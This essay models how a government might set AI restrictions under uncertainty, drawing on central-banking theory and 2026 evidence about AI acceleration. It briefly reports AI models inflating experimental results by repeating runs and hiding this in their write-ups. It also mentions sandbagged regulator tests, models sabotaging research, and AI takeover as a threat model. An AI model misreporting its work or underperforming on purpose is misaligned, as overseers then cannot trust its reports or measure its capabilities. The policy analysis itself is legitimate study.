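All the robust rules in the table are stronger than the ordinary one, but the difference shrinks as the errors become more specific. When model errors stay constant over time, the strengthening disappears. The response to output stays about the same, and the response to inflation falls towards 1, the level below which the model economy becomes unstable. Unlike the rule in the second row, the rules in the last two rows are chosen to keep the economy stable under the largest possible errors, not to minimise losses.

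Onatski and Stock suggest that the strong rules appear because the worst case for a central bank is an economy that would spiral out of control on its own and hardly reacts to interest rates. Only a very forceful rule can stabilise such an economy, but the same rule causes a lot of volatility if the original model was right. The argument applies to AI if acceleration might feed on itself and restrictions might be weak, but it holds only if stricter restrictions would still work. If evasion makes a restriction useless at any strictness, tightening it adds to the burden without bringing stability.

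Measurement error made little difference to the rule designed to guard against a mixture of shocks and model errors. Even with the largest errors Onatski and Stock tried, its response to inflation stayed between 4.6 and 5.9. The worst possible economies are so bad that somewhat less reliable data hardly change how the bank prepares for them.

A rule that guards against unspecified errors can still be fragile. In *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Williams (2003) designed such a rule for a slightly different version of the same economy, in which the bank reacts with a delay. When they changed the model's coefficients by amounts well within the range the data allow, the rule made the economy unstable. A milder rule, based on one the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, remained stable under considerably larger changes. The forceful rule failed because, as Brainard warned, a stronger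 response magnifies any mistake about how interest rates affect output, and the rule's design did not account for this.

Onatski and Williams therefore estimated the model's errors from data before choosing a rule. They found that the most damaging errors are often very slow-moving. In their model, an overheated economy causes a lasting rise in inflation, and the size of that rise is poorly measured. Guarding against errors in that estimate requires a forceful rule. When they counted only errors that play out over business cycles, with periods of 6 to 32 quarters, the minimax responses to inflation and output fell from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.5 and 0.5. Those responses equal the ones in Taylor's rule and are below the 2.1 and 1.2 that would be best with no model uncertainty.

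Onatski and Williams think central banks should give slow-moving errors less weight, because their model describes short-run fluctuations and because banks mainly want to smooth business cycles. That makes sense for interest rates, but a government worried about AI acceleration can't discount these errors. It needs to know whether a speed-up will persist and compound over many years, which is hard to judge from a short record.

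Their results also show how much an average-case planner's response depends on its prior beliefs. With few assumptions about the possible errors, the planner attenuates its response, to 1.5 for inflation and 0.25 for output, because a forceful rule would destabilise many of the economies it considers possible. Onatski and Williams then assumed that most possible economies would be stable under Taylor's rule. That assumption alone raised the average-case responses to 2.7 and 1.2, making the response to inflation stronger than that of either the ordinary rule or the minimax planner.

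Uncertainty about the persistence of shocks had a smaller effect. When it was the only source of uncertainty, the average-case response to inflation rose from 2.10 to 2.14 and the response to output from 1.20 to 1.36. Both changes are in the direction Barlevy's mechanism predicts, but in this economy the mechanism would hardly change what the central bank does. It matters much more when the plausible values of ρ are close to 1.

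### When one kind of miss is worse

To drop the symmetry of the quadratic loss, economists often use the "linex" loss function, short for linear-exponential:

loss = exp(by) − by − 1

Here exp is the exponential function and b is a positive number that sets how lopsided the loss is. The loss is zero when y is on target. It rises steeply when y is far above target, because the exponential term dominates, but grows roughly in a straight line when y is far below, where that term almost vanishes. With b = 1, progress that is two units too fast causes a loss of 4.4, compared with 1.1 for progress that is two units too slow.

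Suppose the policy effect k is known, strictness has no direct cost, and y is the expected miss, x − kr, plus noise that follows a bell curve with variance s². The average of exp(by) is then exp(b × the expected miss + b²s²/2), because the large positive errors raise the average by more than the negative ones lower it. The expected loss is

exp(b(x − kr) + b²s²/2) − b(x − kr) − 1

Changing r slightly leaves this the same only when the exponential equals 1, so that the term inside it is zero. The best response is therefore

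r = (x + bs²/2) / k

With k, x and b all equal to 1, the government chooses 1 if there is no noise, 1.125 if the noise has variance 0.25, and 1.5 if it has variance 1. With variance 1, it aims to be half a unit below its target on average, just as a driver leaves early for a flight when traffic is unpredictable. Ignoring the noise and staying at 1 in that case would raise the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.65.

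Noisier evidence now makes the response stronger, whereas under a quadratic loss it made no difference. A government with this loss function restricts AI even when its best estimate of the excess is zero. With x = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, it chooses 0.5. The same formula applies to someone who thinks slow progress is worse, for example because it delays medical treatments. For that person b is negative and noisier evidence leads to weaker restrictions, so two people who agree on the facts can respond to the same uncertainty in opposite ways.

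Doubt about the policy effect reduces the extra strictness and can reverse it. Suppose the effect also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 1, and is unrelated to the noise. With the noise variance at 1, the best response is 1.5 if the effect is known, 1.32 if its variance is 0.25 and 0.65 if its variance is 1. At a variance of about 0.54, the government chooses 1, the same as under certainty. So even someone who thinks overly fast progress is much worse than overly slow progress could favour a weaker response than under certainty, if they know little enough about what the restrictions would do.

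When the loss is more lopsided, a little uncertainty about the policy's effect can strengthen the response rather than weaken it. If b is 2, the government chooses a response of 2 when it knows the effect, 2.19 when the variance is 0.1, and 1.74 when the variance is 0.25. At the lower variance, a larger response is worthwhile because it guards against a small risk that the policy is too weak. As uncertainty grows, the response itself becomes a major source of dangerous outcomes, so the government cuts back.

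*Macroprudential policy under uncertainty*, by Saleem Bahaj and Angus Foulis, reaches a similar conclusion for bank regulators, who have more to fear from a financial crisis than from a system that is slightly too safe. If that difference is large enough and the regulator's tool works well enough on average, uncertainty about either the tool or the state of the financial system calls for more active policy. Bank regulators resemble a government facing AI acceleration more closely than a central bank does, because many of their tools are new and they can't directly observe the stability they are trying to protect.

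### When there is a threshold to avoid

The linex loss rises smoothly, but some people think of AI risk as a cliff. Suppose nothing bad happens until the excess pace passes a critical level, after which the government loses control and suffers a fixed loss. Let that loss be 10, the critical level 2 and the best estimate of the excess 1, with k and λ both 1. The government wants to minimise

10 × (probability that y is above 2) + r²

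The policymaker acts only because it is uncertain about x. If it knew that x was 1, it would do nothing, because it would be safely below the threshold.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of crossing if the government does nothing | Best response (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Under 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.47 |

Adding noise at first calls for a stronger response, because crossing the threshold becomes a real possibility. At very high levels of noise, the best response weakens again even though the danger is greater, because the outcome depends mostly on luck and extra strictness barely changes the odds. The possibility that we are close to the threshold is therefore a better argument for restricting AI than having no idea what will happen.

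A threshold can also justify giving up. If the excess were known to be 6, getting back to 2 would require r = 4 and cost 16, which is more than the loss of 10 from staying above the threshold. This conclusion depends on the loss being fixed at 10. The government should keep trying if the damage keeps growing beyond the threshold, or if the loss is human extinction and the government values avoiding it at far more than 10.

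Uncertain policy effects weaken the response here too. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, giving the policy effect a variance of 1 lowers the best response from 0.58 to 0.40. Above r = 1, more strictness would raise the chance of crossing the threshold, because the extra spread in outcomes would outweigh the lower average.

Central banks also face a threshold, because they can't cut interest rates far below zero, and an economy that gets stuck there with falling prices may be hard to rescue. Schnabel gives this as another case where Brainard's principle doesn't hold. When a shock threatens to push inflation down and rates are already near their lower limit, the bank should cut quickly, before it runs out of room to cut. The equivalent for AI would be a restriction that works only before some event, such as the public release of a powerful model's weights, the numbers needed to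 run it. The government can't recall the weights afterwards, so if it waits for better evidence, the restriction could come too late to work.

### Acting in order to learn

Stronger action can also produce better evidence. If a government applies a restriction of strictness r and knows what would have happened otherwise, it can estimate the policy's effect per unit of strictness with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome divided by r. If that standard deviation is 0.5, raising the restriction from 0.5 to 1 cuts the standard error from 1 to 0.5. The stricter policy causes more volatility now but reduces the uncertainty that would make the government cautious later.

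Bahaj and Foulis show that a sufficiently patient regulator may therefore respond more actively when it is less sure of its tool's effects, the opposite of Brainard's advice. But they note that Svensson and Noah Williams found in 2007 that deliberate experiments often had very modest benefits. They add that natural experiments can provide some of the same information, and that voters may not like being experimented on. With AI, countries that adopt different rules would provide natural experiments without any of them having to be stricter than it otherwise would, although developers who move between those countries would make the results harder to interpret.

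Bahaj and Foulis argue that the private sector's uncertainty can also justify a stronger response. When a regulator raises capital requirements, banks may infer that it has seen a danger, and so become more careful on their own. If they are unsure what the regulator is trying to achieve, they learn less from its decision, and the regulator has to do more itself. Similarly, an AI developer that saw a new restriction as political theatre would do only what the rule required. The government could then make the rule stricter, but publishing the evidence behind it might achieve the same result with less burden.

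## What the evidence on AI acceleration leaves uncertain

Most of the examples so far set the excess pace of AI progress, x, at 1, which is right if progress has doubled and safeguards can handle only the old pace. The main evidence for the doubling is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is also evidence about how long the excess will last (ρ).

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for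 the work. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most, but not all, of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

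The evidence METR could publish is mostly a benchmark trend. It comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit about equally well.

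The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison unfair to it.

Subtracting one from each speed multiple gives the excess pace:

| Estimate | Speed multiple | Excess pace (x) |
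|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.0 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| Benchmark trend, main analysis | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| Benchmark trend, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Benchmark trend, all developers | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The subtraction assumes that safeguards could only just handle the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The *Technical primer* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. The central excess falls to 0.7 if safeguards could handle 1.3 times the 2024–2025 pace, and rises to 1.2 if they were already falling behind and could handle only 0.8 times that pace.

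### Why the mean is above the middle estimate

METR's range extends 1.0 above the central excess of 1 but only 0.7 below it. This asymmetry is common with speed multiples. If an estimated multiple of 2 is off by a factor of 1.5, the true multiple is either 3 or 1.33, so x can be further above its estimate than below it.

Say the excess is 1 with a probability of one half, and 0.3 or 2 with a probability of one quarter each. The middle estimate is 1, but the mean is

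0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.075

Under certainty equivalence the response depends on the mean. With k and λ both at 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.54.

That is a small correction, and the probabilities are only an example, since "would not be surprised" is not a probability. A longer tail matters much more. Giving an excess of 5 a one in ten chance, and scaling down the other probabilities to fit, raises the mean to 1.47 and the response to 0.73, although the middle estimate is still 1. So the average-case answer depends heavily on the probability a government gives to speeds far above METR's range.

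### What is causing the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It calls this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to Brinsa, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

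The cause matters because it affects how long the excess lasts. Suppose, using invented rates, that the part of the excess caused by AI is self-reinforcing and grows by a fifth each year, while the rest halves. If AI's initial share is 80%, an excess of 1 becomes 1.06 after a year and keeps growing. If its initial share is 50%, the excess falls to 0.85 after one year, is still about 0.85 after two, and is back above 1 after four. In the second case, a government that watched only the total could decide after two years that the problem was going away, even though the part caused by AI had grown by 44%.

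AI seems to speed up researchers' own work much more than it speeds up AI progress overall. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would require an individual speed-up of roughly that size.

The argument assumes that a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If both used to contribute equally to growth and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Improving software takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase ninefold (three squared). Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a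 range of about 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

A fixed amount of help from AI speeds up progress only temporarily, because each new improvement is harder to find. AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at double its old pace. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examines another limit. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. For example, it can at most double the output of someone who spends half their time coding, even if AI makes the coding instant.

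### Telling a jump from compounding

A year of benchmark scores is poor evidence about ρ. Suppose the scores show that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Progress could have jumped once by a year's worth, with the old pace before and after. The pace could also have doubled at the start and stayed there, or climbed steadily from the old rate to three times that rate. The total is the same in each case, but the next year would bring one year's worth of progress if the old pace continues after the jump, two if the doubled pace holds, and four if the pace keeps climbing as before. In the persistence model, ρ is about 0 for the jump, about 1 for the doubled pace and above 1 for the climbing pace.

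Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. The scores of later unreleased models do not fit that pattern, which helps rule it out.

METR's data could still fit a jump followed by a smaller speed-up. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos matches the data quite well if progress also runs about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. The post also suggests that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would be a sign of compounding, but dprkay says the error bars are so large that the pattern could be noise.

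Comparing developers gives a less alarming explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Since each company has sped up once, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may come from the same change in training methods, made later.

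Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the part of this account about 2024. Three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, and the best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. But several curves that keep getting steeper also fit each measure well, so the data could not determine the growth rate. The fourth measure, on which models have few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

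nostalgebraist's explanation conflicts with METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The two also lead to different forecasts. If a new training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should stay fast but get no faster, at least until the next such method. If AI's help with research caused it, and that help keeps growing quickly enough, progress should get faster still. Another year of scores would be strong evidence either way, though a government that waited for them would also have to live with whatever progress that year brought.

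*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This evidence concerns the mechanism rather than the trend. It favours a high ρ, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links: better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress accelerates by itself only if the whole loop is strong enough for each round of improvement to lead to a larger one.

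Davidson thinks the recent evidence is strongest for the link from better models to more research work. Since progress doubled without faster growth in compute, compute can't be as strict a limit as some economists believed. Compute could still become a strict limit later, when researchers have far more ideas than chips to test them on. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research sooner, but only moderately towards expecting runaway growth afterwards, which he thinks "could go either way". Even without runaway growth, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A government could therefore face a large x for years even if ρ never exceeds 1.

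### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026: pretraining loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

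This does not mean that x is 6, because loss understates progress before 2026 and so exaggerates the change since. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but through later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes more generally in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

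Capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use the extra text they can generate while working on an answer.

Whether the faster fall in loss will last is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. A company can clear a backlog only once, so the jump would have low persistence.

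The way OpenAI measured the loss could also explain part of the curve's shape. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. But with less than a year of data since February, the loss record is better evidence that something changed at OpenAI than that the change is self-reinforcing.

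### Can AI do the research alone?

So far, AI mostly speeds up human researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". If AI could do this, the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research would depend less on how many human researchers there are and how many hours they work.

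In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent paper on a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a comparable technique, and gave each one 3,000 hours on a graphics chip. The models had to think of an idea, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results.

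On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or omitted it. Researchers therefore have to check the work, which takes some of the time that AI was supposed to save them.

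Carrying out a known idea was also difficult. Newer models that were probably trained on the paper still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly recreating the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to recreate it but gave up after several failed experiments.

None of this contradicts METR's estimate. A model that can't complete a research project can still write code and run experiments for somebody who can, so x can be large even if AI makes few discoveries alone. The test is better evidence about ρ, because it suggests that human researchers were still a bottleneck in the autumn of 2026. But it covers only one technique, and both companies have since released newer models. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

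### What evidence behind closed doors does to the model set

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where its findings depended on redacted evidence, but could not show that evidence.

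Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could speed up other AI developers. If so, publishing them would itself raise x. But this is a weaker reason not to show the evidence to a government in confidence, and Mowshowitz urges the US Congress to subpoena it.

Redaction enlarges the set of models that a government using robust control has to consider, because the government can't use data it hasn't seen to rule models out. Anthropic and METR can reject the hypothesis of a single jump, but someone with only the public models' scores can't. In the earlier detection-error example, a government with 25 readings of the excess pace chose a response of 0.67, and one with four readings chose 0.92. If a company has 25 readings and publishes only four, withholding the other 21 makes a government using robust control stricter, whatever those readings contain.

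With minimax over a range of values, by contrast, the effect of missing evidence depends on which end of the range it widens. If x lies between 0.3 and 2, and k and λ are both 1, the minimax response is 1. It rises to 1.5 if missing evidence means the government can't rule out an excess of 3, but stays at 1 if only the lower limit changes, falling to 0.1. The minimax-regret response changes in both cases, from 0.58 to 0.83 when the upper limit rises and to 0.53 when the lower limit falls. So a government has to consider what the hidden evidence might plausibly show as well as how much of it there is.

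More measurements reduce the noise in published data, but they may not reduce the uncertainty caused by secrecy, because a company can keep redacting its results each year. Some measurements also get worse with time. Anthropic's benchmarks, for example, increasingly have too few hard questions left to distinguish its best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

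### When companies choose what to publish

Selective disclosure can also bias the estimate of x. Under certainty equivalence, a government can ignore noise around the mean, but it has to account for how the evidence was selected when it estimates that mean.

Suppose the true excess is 1 and a company has two independent readings, each equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. If it publishes only the lower one, the published figure averages 0.75. If it has four readings and publishes the lowest, the average drops to 0.56, and a government that takes the published figure at face value would set r at 0.28 on average instead of 0.5. The government could correct for this if it knew how many readings there were and how the company chose between them, but it usually knows neither.

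Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a true statement can mislead. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

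Someone who read only the public wording might have spread their belief evenly between no speed-up and a doubling. Their average for x would be 0.5, about half the 0.97 that the indicator implied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

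The February report had a similar problem. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared later.

Both cases lean towards understating the acceleration, but two cases are not enough to estimate a bias. A company may also want to impress investors or rivals, which would push its figures up. METR's headline estimate is less exposed to either motive, because METR saw the evidence before the redactions and controlled its own conclusions. However, METR says that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its estimate isn't completely free of pressure.

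### A threshold Anthropic met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. As Cotra explains, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

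This statement mixes x with ρ. A company that measured an excess of 0.8 and expected it to grow by 30% would forecast 1.04 and meet the threshold, which corresponds to an excess of 1. A company that had already measured an excess of about 1, but didn't trust the measurement enough to call it an observation, could make the same statement while expecting no further acceleration. The first case is much more concerning for later years, and outsiders can't tell from the filing which case is closer to Anthropic's view.

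## What is known about the effects of slowing AI development

None of the evidence on AI acceleration measures the policy effect, k. A government could know exactly how fast Anthropic is improving its models without knowing how much a limit on computing power would slow that improvement, or whether slower progress would make people safer.

The effect on the pace of development is easier to predict. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speed rises with the square root (an exponent of 0.5) of the computing power ("compute") used for research, so halving that compute cuts the speed to 71% of its original level. With an exponent of 0.3, the speed would fall to 81%, and with an exponent of 1, to 50%. Progress slows in all three cases, as long as developers obey the limit on compute.

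Slower progress could reduce or increase the danger, depending on what happens in the extra time. This uncertainty about the sign of the effect can lead a minimax planner to do nothing. A government could avoid some of this uncertainty by targeting the pace of progress, as the one-line model does, but it cares about that pace only indirectly.

### Why slower progress might or might not be safer

The main argument for slowing down is that safety research takes time. Researchers have to learn how to test models, understand what happens inside them, and make them pursue the goals their developers intend. Slower progress gives researchers more time to do this before each more capable model arrives.

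Restrictions could also weaken the feedback loop. If AI systems do less of the research, next year's progress depends less on this year's, which lowers both the persistence ρ and the excess pace x. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, adds that limiting AI's role in AI research delays the point at which models could sabotage that research or pass their own goals on to their successors.

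The most familiar objection to slowing AI development is that rivals would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so an American slowdown would slow them too. It could even lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft. But the one-year figure is one group's estimate, and a restriction that lasted longer than China needed to catch up would put developers the American government can't regulate in the lead.

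Countries and companies could also hide some of their AI development. Under an international agreement, a country might keep data centres secret from inspectors. A company might deliberately make its models underperform on the tests a regulator uses to measure progress, although according to the project, auditors could probably detect this.

Slowing AI development also means that existing models stay in use longer. If they are dangerous, each extra month adds risk. Chips that companies can't use for research during a slowdown will still be available when it ends, so progress could then be faster than it was before.

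### Four ways to slow AI development

The AI Futures Project suggests four kinds of rule, with example numbers.

| Rule | Example | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving the most capable models | All compute serves outside customers | Companies stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | An outside company generates training data for the developer |
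| Age limit on models that help with AI research | At least nine months old | Auditors misjudge what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Companies put pressure on the risk assessors |

The project recommends starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then using either the compute shares or the age limit while moving towards the cap on risk, which it considers the best option if done well.

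Requiring companies to publish whatever they do with this compute makes the safety share easier to enforce. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because many projects do both. With publication, a company that uses the compute to improve its models bears the whole expense and shares the benefit with its competitors. But companies may then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement works.

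Fixed compute shares also add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The project would prefer that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter models can help with safety research. A cap on risk could achieve this, because it lets companies advance quickly whenever they can show that this is safe. But a risk cap relies on assessors' judgement, and a government could more easily abuse it to punish a company it disliked.

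The project illustrates the cap with the "takeoff period" between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In its example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that AI irreversibly takes control. The cap lowers the risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The project offers these numbers only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

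### Nineteen days without two models

Governments have restricted frontier AI too rarely to test such guesses. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It had released Fable widely that week, but only a few customers had access to Mythos, the more advanced model. Anthropic objected that the order did not specify the national security concerns, and called the episode a misunderstanding.

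The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing those concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The episode showed that the American government can get a company to withdraw a model within hours. It also showed that a rule can affect more people than it names, since an order about foreign nationals led to the models going offline for everyone. It provides almost no evidence of how restrictions affect the pace of AI progress, because the order concerned only who could use two finished models. Anthropic may have continued its research as before, and may even have had more chips for it while customers couldn't use the models.

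The effect of even a much harsher order would have been hard to detect in the data. If the order had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for 19 days in a year when the company was moving at twice its old pace, the company would have made about 1.9 years' worth of old-pace progress instead of 2. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

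With so little experience to draw on, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example to ask what a government could promise before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the model, a developer divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Its compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers.

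The danger at any moment is a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI if it has not happened yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger of each advance in capability, which is the same whether the advance takes a week or a year. S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured by the protection it gives, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the hazards over the whole period sum to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The project's 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39.

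This shows when a pause helps. While it lasts, state hazard continues but step hazard stops. If development afterwards resumes exactly where it left off, a month's pause lowers H by roughly

(knowledge gained during the month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of the current model

Suppose the current model has a hazard of 0.01 a month and the later hazard adds up to 0.7, which means about a 50% chance of catastrophe. A one-month pause then lowers the total risk if the month of safety research removes more than 1.4% of the later hazard. This threshold is low because the current model is fairly safe in this example. If its hazard were 0.1 a month, the research would have to remove about 14%.

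In Gan's scenario, pausing is worthwhile until nearly 16 months into the 18-month takeoff. After that, pausing does more harm than good, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little further danger lies ahead. A one-year pause at the start, with compute moved from capability research to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

The early start conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. Gan finds that waiting is better mainly if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and knowledge about early models also becomes obsolete. If the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff period and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time to begin a pause is about nine months into the takeoff. Even then, the later pause lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than a pause at the start (48 versus 45).

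### Promising both safety and speed

The government in Gan's model wants to stay within two limits. The hazard must never exceed 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake.

Whether the government can keep both promises depends on safety productivity, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. Gan sets it by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the project's reduction from 75% to 40%. At this "fitted" value, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The government has to commit to a rule before it learns the true value, so a promise is guaranteed only if it holds under that rule for every value the government can't rule out. This is worst-case planning, so the lowest of those values determines whether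 the government can guarantee both promises.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. With every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. Safety productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule for timing the pauses.

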